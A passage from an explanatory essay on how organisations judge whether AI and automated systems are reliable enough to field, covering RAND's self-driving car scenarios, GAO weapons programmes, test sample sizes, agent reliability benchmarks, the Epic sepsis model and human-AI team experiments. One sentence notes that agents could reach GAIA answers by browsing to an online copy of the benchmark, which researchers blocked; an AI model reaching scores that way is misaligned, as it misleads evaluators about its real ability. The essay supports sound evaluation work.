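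RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures in the study. In the first, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, and improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035. Buyers are wary, so the cars take 40 years to reach 80 percent of the miles driven, but they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. Buyers adopt these faster, and they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

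The early cars do better partly because they have 20 more years to replace human drivers. Kalra and Groves also assume that cars learn from the miles they drive, so the early cars improve sooner. This is Gans's learning by use, except that here use repairs faults as well as revealing them.

The 500 futures are what-if scenarios, not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the growth in traffic, the spread of automated cars, their safety at the start and later, and how far older ones can be upgraded. The model then calculates the resulting deaths, so its results depend on inputs that nobody could measure in 2017. Still, a conclusion that holds across so many combinations of inputs is harder to dismiss than one based on a single guess.

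A more serious limitation is that the early policy always starts with a car that really is 10 percent safer. In the hospital example, this would mean already knowing that the system is good, so nobody would run a trial. RAND's result is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from a system that already does better than people, but it does not justify fielding a system when nobody knows whether it does better.

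For cars, that knowledge is hard to get. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that a developer would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. Asked how regulators would know that a car was safer than a human driver, Kalra replied that no one yet knew how to demonstrate it (Said, 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). A regulator who insists on proof from test driving alone will therefore wait for decades. If she instead requires a car to be only 10 percent safer than a human driver, she may still admit one that is 10 percent worse unless she has some other kind of evidence.

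Critics also worry about public reaction. Barkenbus (2018) warns that imposing a technical fix on a sceptical public can produce a backlash that sets the technology back. Kalra and Groves accept this. Groves told Said that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years" if the public was not ready for the first deaths.

However, the strict policy in RAND's pair of futures also delays the cars by 20 years, so the risk of a backlash that might delay them just as long is a poor reason to choose it. That risk is a better reason to wait a few years for a car that is clearly safer than a human driver. Kalra herself thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than a human driver and nearly perfect.

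The model also omits hacking, which could turn many cars into weapons at once. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the peer-reviewed report. This connection is less troubling because RAND put a version of the model online for anyone to rerun with other inputs.

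### Weapon programmes that started too soon

RAND's argument depends on an early start bringing the benefits sooner, and in American weapons programmes it often has not. The middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast track, is supposed to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technology. GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7 of a nine-level scale, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programmes had started at level 3 or 4.

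GAO found that seven of eight programmes currently on the fast track still had immature technology. The B-52 bomber's engine replacement programme, which has since left the fast track, is now expected to take 14 years from its start to deliver a first usable capability. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter programme started with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO sees growing evidence that programmes on the fast track "are not delivering fieldable capabilities faster".

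Eleven programmes started without identifying their critical technologies, so they did not know what they needed to mature. The Army put its XM30 infantry vehicle on the fast track in 2018 but identified the critical technologies only this year, and several turned out to be immature. Listing these technologies costs little compared with building a vehicle, and without the list a programme cannot reliably predict when it will deliver.

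The immature technology may not explain the whole difference in time, because replacing a bomber's engines and building an updated fighter are different jobs. GAO also studied when programmes began development, mostly of hardware, not when troops received an unfinished product. A department can install a chat tool in a day, but if the tool proves unreliable, staff have to correct its work or stop using it, and the time saved at the start may be lost in much the same way.

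GAO also wrote in June that every month of delay leaves troops relying longer on older, less capable equipment. It wants the department to deliver a small working version first and add to it later. In July, it recommended that fast-track programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. Under this approach, a system fielded early would have fewer functions, but each would work.

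### What moves the balance

An organisation needs less evidence before fielding a system if it can easily withdraw it. Switching off the software is usually easier than returning to the old way of working, because the organisation may have dismissed the people who used to do the work, or users may refuse to go back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

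Fielding is also easier to reverse when one company owns the vehicles. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, note that Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. Waymo can recall its own taxis much more easily than a regulator could recall automated cars from the millions of buyers in RAND's futures, although withdrawing the taxis would not undo any injuries they had caused.

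A system that makes fewer errors can still do as much harm, or more, if its errors are more severe. In the hospital, a good system reduces errors from 5 percent to 4 percent, but if each remaining error did 25 percent more harm on average, the gain would disappear. Where one failure could kill many people, good average performance offers little reassurance, because there may be no chance to withdraw the system and carry on. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments might prohibit a new technology in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk of disaster is low enough. An organisation can likewise keep a system out of its own most dangerous tasks until that risk is low enough.

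How much harm delay does depends on how badly people manage without the system. Barkenbus notes that about 100 people die in car crashes on American roads every day, so holding back a safer car does a lot of harm. Clinicians who write their own notes for another three months lose time, but their patients are probably no worse off. Advocates of speed also tend to assume the system works when they count its benefits. The hospital's trial leads to 25 extra errors only if the system is good, and a soldier loses nothing by waiting for a tool that would have misled him.

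Consent matters because the people who bear the early risk may not be those who benefit. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a cyclist beside it has not agreed to the risk. In its totals, RAND counts a life saved and a life lost equally, whether or not the person had agreed to the risk.

The hospital example suggests a way to judge whether fielding is fair to the first patients. At a probability of 0.7, the expected error rate during the first three months of fielding is 5.2 percent, compared with 5 percent if the team works alone. Those patients would be taking an extra risk for the benefit of later ones, and the manager should not impose it on them without asking. At 0.95, the expected rate is 4.2 percent, so the first patients can expect to benefit themselves, and the manager could defend her decision to them.

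## Setting a reliability target and reading a partial test

The hospital manager could compare her options only because she knew how often her team made mistakes and could guess how likely the system was to do better. In practice, she would have to measure her team's error rate and base her estimate for the system on evidence. Before she sees any results, she should also decide how reliable the system must be, because afterwards it is tempting to settle for whatever it achieved.

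### Working out a target

A sensible target starts from how well people do without the system. The earlier example did this crudely because it treated all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the hospital is considering software that monitors ward patients for a dangerous condition. Out of every 1,000 patients, 20 develop it. Without the software, the nurses catch 14 of the 20 and raise 20 false alarms.

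The software flags 90 percent of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90 percent of those who don't (its specificity). It therefore catches 18 of the 20 patients with the condition but raises 98 false alarms among the other 980. Compared with the nurses, it misses four fewer patients but raises 78 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than 19.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

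The manager can turn this reasoning into a target. If she wants software that misses only two of the 20, and does no more harm overall than the nurses do, the number of false alarms she can allow depends on how bad a miss is:

| Harm of one miss, counted in false alarms | Harm from the nurses' errors per 1,000 patients | False alarms the software may raise | Specificity it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
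| 10 | 80 | 60 | 94 percent |
| 20 | 140 | 100 | 90 percent |
| 50 | 320 | 220 | 78 percent |

So the same software fails the target in the first row, barely meets it in the second and meets it easily in the third. Which row applies depends on what happens to a patient whose condition goes unnoticed and on what a nurse neglects while she answers a false alarm, so no engineer can tell the manager which to use. The manager only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below 20.

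The nurses' own error rate may be harder to get, because the hospital's records may not show the cases they missed. The harm from each false alarm is also unlikely to stay constant. In laboratory experiments, some people who had no way to check alarms ignored nearly all of them once at least half were false. The table also shows how the software performs alone, not how the nurses perform when working with it.

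### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The software is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy. Software that never raised an alarm would be correct for 980 of them, which is 98 percent accuracy.

The nurse gets 116 alarms, of which 18 are real, or about one in six. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Raising the software's sensitivity to 99 percent would hardly change it, because the 98 false alarms would remain. Raising the specificity to 99 percent would cut the false alarms to about ten, and then nearly two alarms in three would be real. Specificity matters more here because the event is rare, so most of the opportunities for error come from people who don't have it.

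The share of alarms that are real also depends on the ward. In an intensive care unit where 20 percent of patients develop the condition, the same software would raise 180 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 69 percent would be real. A hospital that relied on those results and installed the software on an ordinary ward would find a much lower share of real alarms there. The manager should therefore set separate limits for misses and false alarms, and work out both for her own patients.

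### The 70 percent rule

Many writers on automation offer a simpler target. They cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who concluded in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) that an aid tends to be worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still gives the threshold as 70 to 75 percent.

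The best account of the evidence behind the 70 percent figure is in *Separation Management*, by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), who wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to give to more air traffic controllers. By their count, Wickens and Dixon had pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies. Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

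This way of scoring loses a lot of information, because a large effect in a small study can get the same zero as no effect. Rein and colleagues redid the analysis using the size of each effect. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly for lacking a usable comparison with unaided people, and added three. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent, but the interval ran from 39 to 72, so this is only weak confirmation of the earlier result.

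Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks, in which the aid helped with a secondary job. Without those two studies there would be no crossing point to estimate. At a similar reliability of 67 percent, other aids improved performance in an artificial visual search by about three standard deviations but made almost no difference to certified air traffic controllers.

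One of the two studies that found harm is more informative than the average because it compared two aids that were each right 60 percent of the time but made different kinds of error. The first caught every event but gave a false alarm on 80 percent of the occasions when nothing had happened, and it made performance worse by more than two standard deviations. The second never gave a false alarm but missed 80 percent of the events. It made one measure worse by about one standard deviation and slightly improved another. So the kind of error mattered a great deal, even at the same accuracy.

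A person who ignored a poor aid would lose nothing, so the harm must come from people following it or from the attention it takes up. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* warns that people may keep depending on an aid after it has become so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it. But a poor aid need not do harm. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. The 85 and 96 percent aids improved people's performance, while the 60 percent aid did not improve it but was not found to make it worse.

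*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports that inspectors were faster and more accurate when an AI showed them where it had detected a fault, although it was right only 70 percent of the time. Some writers have taken more recent results like this one as evidence against the threshold. However, the study compared this AI with one that gave no such explanation, not with inspectors working alone, so it can't show that using the AI was better than working without one.

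The 70 percent figure is therefore a reasonable warning that a poor aid can hurt busy people, but it is a bad pass mark. An aid that is right 75 percent of the time would add little to a team that is right 95 percent of the time alone. The team's own errors are still a better starting point for setting a target.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the manager has set her target and the system gets all 300 test cases right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*. After 300 correct answers in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To bring the bound down to 0.1 percent, she needs about 3,000.

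One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a test with one failure needs about 475 cases to support the claim that 300 cases without a failure would have supported. For rare events, only the cases where the event occurs count toward *n*. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 percent of patients with the dangerous condition, the manager needs 300 patients who have it, all of them flagged. If 2 percent of patients have the condition, she would have to follow about 15,000 patients to find those 300.

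A manager who insists on a test with no failures can reject a system that meets her target. For example, a system that fails once in 2,000 cases has half the failure rate that a 0.1 percent target allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. She can avoid this by running a larger test and allowing a few failures, provided she sets the number of cases and the number of allowed failures in advance.

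*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same calculation to estimate how far self-driving cars must be driven to show that they are safe. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This test would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating their actual death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

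The number of years in that estimate depends on the size of the fleet. With 2,500 cars, the 275 million miles would take six months. A larger fleet doesn't reduce the miles required, and one death during the test would raise them to about 435 million. Less serious harm is much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock put the rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so a developer could show that its cars injured no more people than human drivers did after about 3.9 million miles without an injury. To infer anything about deaths from that result, the developer would have to assume that injuries and deaths are related in the same way for its cars as for human drivers.

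All these figures also depend on the cases being independent, which test cases often aren't. Suppose the 300 cases are clinical notes, ten from each of 30 clinicians, and the system's results on notes by the same clinician have a modest correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 notes are then equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. Adding notes from new clinicians would help more than adding notes from the same 30.

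### Long jobs and repeated attempts

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job, so a small failure rate at each step adds up. If it must get 50 steps right and succeeds at each 99 percent of the time, it has a 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, chance of finishing the job correctly. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives an example where 20 steps at 95 percent each leave a 36 percent chance of success.

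Both calculations assume that steps fail independently. Positive correlation between errors would raise the completion rate above the calculated figure, although Alenezi calls that figure an upper bound because real errors are often correlated. If all of the agent's failures fell in the same 1 percent of jobs, for example, it would complete the other 99 percent. An agent that noticed and undid half of its mistakes would also do better than calculated, finishing about 78 percent of the 50-step jobs.

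Testing whole jobs is safer than multiplying figures for single steps because it requires no assumption about how errors within a job are related. If errors are independent, an agent must get about 99.9 percent of its steps right to finish 95 percent of 50-step jobs, and showing that takes 3,000 error-free steps. Sixty error-free jobs also contain 3,000 steps, and they support the 95 percent claim directly.

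Headlines about how long AI agents can work often refer to tasks the agents complete only half the time. METR, a research organisation that measures what agents can do, reports an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it has a given chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 percent chance and 27 minutes for an 80 percent chance. The length of task an agent is useful for therefore depends on how often its user can accept failure. Newer models do better. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50 percent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is as far as METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably.

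An agent that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a programmer who can run it three times and recognise a good result, but it is useless for a job that nobody checks. Even 80 percent is low by most workplaces' standards, because five tasks in a row would all succeed only about a third of the time.

### Measuring how dependable an agent is

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure dependability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two standard sets of test tasks, or benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require the agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

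They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions as a hurried user might, made the agent's tools fail at random with a probability of 20 percent, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. From the results they calculated 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike
- robustness to rewording, faults and changes of format
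- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how badly.

The first three groups make up an overall reliability score from 0 to 1. The score excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of fast progress in capability improved reliability only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

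This conclusion depends somewhat on the scale. The weakest agent already scored 0.69, which left less room to improve, and the best agent closed more than half of the gap between that and a perfect score. The overall score also combines measures whose importance varies greatly between jobs. Consistency, for example, is (2*p* − 1)² for a task that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs. Five successes or five failures out of five both score 1, while four successes out of five score 0.36. The least accurate agent therefore scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than several agents that solved three or four times as many tasks.

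The separate measures are more useful to someone setting a target. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording the instructions reduced accuracy to between 76 and 96 percent of its original level, depending on the agent. Newer models are better at estimating how often they will succeed overall, but not always at telling which tasks they will get wrong. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 at identifying those tasks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An organisation that had people check only the answers this agent was unsure about would catch few of its mistakes.

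Of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26. An agent that passed all 26 could still fail 11 percent of similar tasks, and running each task five times does not change this much, since the tasks are the same. On GAIA, agents could reach the answers in three ways, including browsing to a copy of the benchmark online, and the researchers had to block all three.

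Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

### When the work differs from the test

Distribution shift can make even a large, clean test misleading. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says data should be both sound (each example is legitimate) and complete (the examples cover everything the system will meet). Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are difficult to collect and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated.

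A system that does well in testing can fail more often in use if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a vehicle-recognition system fails on 1 percent of images taken in clear weather and 20 percent of those taken in fog. If a tenth of the test images show fog, its overall failure rate is 2.9 percent. In a region where half the days are foggy, the rate is 10.5 percent. A tester who has recorded the results for each condition separately can predict this by reweighting them to match the region's weather, but she needs enough cases of each condition. If only 30 of her 300 images show fog and the system gets all 30 right, its failure rate in fog could still be 10 percent. If the test included no snow, reweighting can't predict the failure rate there. Retraining the system on snowy images might help, but as the National Academies committee notes, that produces a new version to test.

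### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a system that met its target in the developer's reported results but missed it in use is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk from the record every few minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

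Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold inside the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 88 percent of these alerts were false.

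Those figures still understate the problem, because clinicians had recognised sepsis in many of the flagged patients without help. The model added information only when it flagged patients whom clinicians had not treated in time. There were 183 such patients, 7 percent of those with sepsis.

Epic objected that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. This is a fair objection to the number of alerts, since a hospital can raise or lower the threshold. But it doesn't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

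A more likely explanation is that the model had partly learned to follow the doctors. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model's AUC was 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but it fell to roughly chance when they left out predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on their suspicions. Because old records include the doctors' actions, a model of this kind can do well when tested on them without giving doctors new information.

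Some of the evidence is more favourable. In a randomised trial in one emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the model's alerts to clinicians and a pharmacist. Patients whose alerts reached the staff got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The setting was different, with a pharmacist ready to act, and even a poor predictor can help if it prompts someone to look at the patient sooner. A hospital needs to know both how well the model predicts and whether its alerts lead to faster treatment.

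Epic revised the model in 2022. According to Casey Ross's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (STAT, 2022), the new version uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and depends less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, so judging the current version by the Michigan figures would be unfair.

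But local training also makes a good score at one hospital weak evidence about another, because hospitals that train the model on their own patients end up with different models. Each hospital has to test its own model on recent patients it did not use for training, and count the misses and false alarms.

### Readiness scales

Organisations that must compare many projects often want a single grade instead of a table of error rates. The US Department of Defense has long used Technology Readiness Levels, the nine-level scale on which GAO judged weapons programmes. Level 1 means researchers have observed the basic principles, and level 9 means the finished system has worked successfully in operation.

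Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in realistic conditions and still fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. The scale also takes no account of the quality of the data, whether users can see why the system gave an answer, or whether they know when to trust it. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, would add five criteria, each with a minimum standard:

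1. Alignment: the system acts within its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement.
2. Justified confidence: tests show that it works across varied conditions, including difficult ones.
3. Governance: somebody is accountable for it, monitors it and can switch it off.
4. Data readiness: the training and test data suit the mission.
5. Human readiness: users have the training and procedures to work with it.

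This is a better checklist than the old scale, and applying its fourth and fifth criteria would have raised useful questions about the Epic model. But it is a proposal, and to argue that it is feasible, Browne and Bailey mainly point to existing test methods. They ask whether a 5 percent error rate would be tolerable for a given mission but don't offer a way to decide. They also leave the minimum standards to the people who apply the framework, so a programme under pressure could set them low.

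*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Alexander Lavin and colleagues, 2022) presents a scale that addresses another weakness by letting a project move back to an earlier level when later work exposes a problem. This suits AI well, because new data or a software update can undo readiness a project has already shown.

A level describes a whole project, but the evidence for it comes from one version doing one job under certain conditions. Two systems could both reach level 7, one after 30 cases without a failure in good weather and the other after 3,000 in all weathers. A manager who receives only the level can't tell them apart, so she should ask for the version tested, the number of cases, the failures of each kind and the conditions in which they occurred.

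## Testing the people and the system together

Even if a manager knows exactly how often her staff and an AI system are each right, she may not know how often they will be right together. Suppose a laboratory's safety officer, working alone, misses 20 of every 100 hazards, and an AI system misses 40. With these same individual scores, the number of hazards they both miss depends on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, she misses 20 percent of the 40 hazards that the system misses, so they both miss 8. If she instead misses half of those 40, they both miss 20, and the laboratory is no safer than it was with the officer alone.

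The 8 percent figure appears in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), a reply to researchers who had judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because the models identified fewer than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour argues that a system with a mediocre score can still be a useful second check, particularly on a night shift, when a tired person might catch only half of the hazards. This is a good reason not to reject a system just because it scores poorly when tested alone, and Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. But the 8 percent is a projection that holds only if the errors are independent, the officer acts on every hazard the system finds, and she stays as careful as before.

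The officer's lapses of attention are plausibly independent of the system's errors, because software doesn't get tired. Their errors are less likely to be independent when both rely on the same information. If a written procedure leaves out a chemical, both will probably miss the danger from it. A tester can measure this overlap by giving the same cases to the officer and the system separately and counting the ones both miss.

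That still doesn't show how the officer will behave once she has the system. If she assumes that anything it hasn't flagged is safe, she may overlook 20 of the hazards it misses, compared with 8 if she were working alone. If she stops looking for unflagged hazards entirely, the team will miss all 40 that the system misses, twice as many as she missed by herself. Radpour accepts that this kind of deference is the most dangerous case. Only a joint test, in which people do the work using the system's output, can detect it.

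Even a system that is better than the staff may not improve their work. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes Danish research in which an AI system recognised cardiac arrests faster and more accurately than emergency call operators. In a later study, operators did not perform significantly better with AI support. False alarms may have reduced their confidence in the system, or the operators may already have been so good that they had little room to improve. The study measured only the results, so it can't show which explanation is right. A joint test should therefore also record what people thought before they saw the output and what they changed afterwards, although asking for a first opinion may change how they use the system.

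### What the Maven figures leave open

The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to identify objects in images and other intelligence, and helps staff choose targets. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to the defence commentary site War on the Rocks. These are the most recent public figures.

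The military can use Maven and its analysts together, even though Maven scored lower than the analysts did. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that people can check the AI's labels in Maven's interface. An analyst who accepted every label would get 60 out of 100 objects right. An analyst who never gave up a correct judgement of her own would get at least 84 right, and could get all 100 if Maven was right about the 16 she got wrong. The published scores are compatible with either result.

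The answer probably depends on how fast she has to work. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock, though many people share the work. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. The department would have to test analysts using Maven at the speed of a real campaign, and count the errors that got past them, to find out who is right. The 2024 figures can't replace that test, and they don't cover the language models, which do a different job from recognising objects.

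### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, which were published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

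When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Combining them also reduced performance on tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain (0.19), but this came from only 34 comparisons and may be due to chance.

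Two experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI show how far apart the results can be. One is the example given earlier, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they identified birds. The last column is what the independence calculation would predict if the team were right whenever either member was:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Prediction from the separate scores |
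|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73 percent | 55 percent | 69 percent | 88 percent |
| Birds | 73 percent | 81 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |

The prediction is 5 points too high for the birds and 19 for the reviews. It assumes that when the person and the AI disagree, the person always picks the right answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people pick better when they are more accurate than the AI, as they were with the birds.

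The researchers have since built an automated version of their analysis that covers generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 26 October 2026) reports the same pattern across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the job, though the researchers warn that this is a correlation. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas they had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis.

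AI agents searched for studies, selected them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the main result is fairly convincing because it agrees with an analysis that people did by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The other 91 percent can show that people did better with the AI than without it, but not that the two together did better than the AI alone. An organisation that wants to know both has to test the people alone, the AI alone and the two together, preferably on the same cases. The results vary too much to use their average as a forecast for any particular workplace.

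### Cases where the AI misleads people

An average over all cases can also hide what happens when the AI is wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied this in one of the largest experiments of its kind, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each went through ten patient cases in a simulation of remote monitoring. They rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each patient was heading for an emergency.

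Every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background. Participants saw some cases without any AI help and others with one of three kinds:

- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- the prediction and the annotations together.

Good performance meant high concern for the patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others. Performance improved by 50 to 60 percent when the AI's predictions were accurate and fell by more than 100 percent when they were most wrong. If performance is the gap in concern between the two groups, a fall that large means participants became more worried about the patients who were safe than about those in danger.

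The annotations did little to prevent this, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, swamped any effect the annotations had. So it would be unwise to assume staff will catch a wrong answer just because the screen also shows them the evidence.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises two minimum requirements that Morey and his colleagues propose for fielding AI where safety is at stake. Organisations should evaluate people and AI together, and do so over the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

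Ordinary testing would rarely meet the second requirement. If a system is wrong about 4 percent of patients, a joint test on 200 ordinary cases would include only about eight of its errors. A hospital can do better by first running the system on past patients with known outcomes, then giving its nurses 50 cases that the system got right and 50 that it got wrong. If the nurses, using the system, are right about 48 of the first 50 and 25 of the second, their accuracy, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, is 0.96 × 96% + 0.04 × 50%, or about 94 percent.

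If nurses without the system are right 90 percent of the time, the system helps overall. But if they would have been right about 40 of the 50 patients it misjudged, it has raised the error rate for those patients from 20 to 50 percent. The hospital needs both results, because a system that improves overall accuracy may still be unacceptable if the patients it misjudges are the ones who die.

The Ohio State experiment is stronger evidence for running this kind of test than for any particular estimate of the damage. Rayo is confident in the results because the experiment had more participants than the 20 to 30 his laboratory's studies usually have. That is reasonable for how nursing students react to these ten patients, but adding participants does not make the patients more varied, and the largest fall in performance comes from the few cases where the AI was most wrong. Twelve licensed nurses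 are also too few to show whether experience offers much protection. The figures do not imply that hospitals should do without such systems. If accurate predictions brought a gain of 55 percent and misleading ones a loss of 100 percent, a system would help on average as long as it misled people in fewer than about 35 percent of cases.

### Deciding which outputs a person must check

A joint test measures a team under one oversight policy, but an organisation usually has many to choose from. It could have people check every output, none, or only the doubtful ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for finding the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target. All are affiliated with Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to businesses and so has a commercial interest in companies testing and deploying agents. They tested the method on a benchmark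 that several of them had helped to create, but they do report results that went against their expectations.

The work in the benchmark is auditing hospital records. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states how confident it is. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agents on the same 750 cases. The method, called READY, then goes as follows:

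1. The organisation defines a correct result and sets a target for how often the agent and its human reviewers must achieve one. The main example uses 76 percent.
2. The agent does every case alone, and the testers record its stated confidence and whether it was right.
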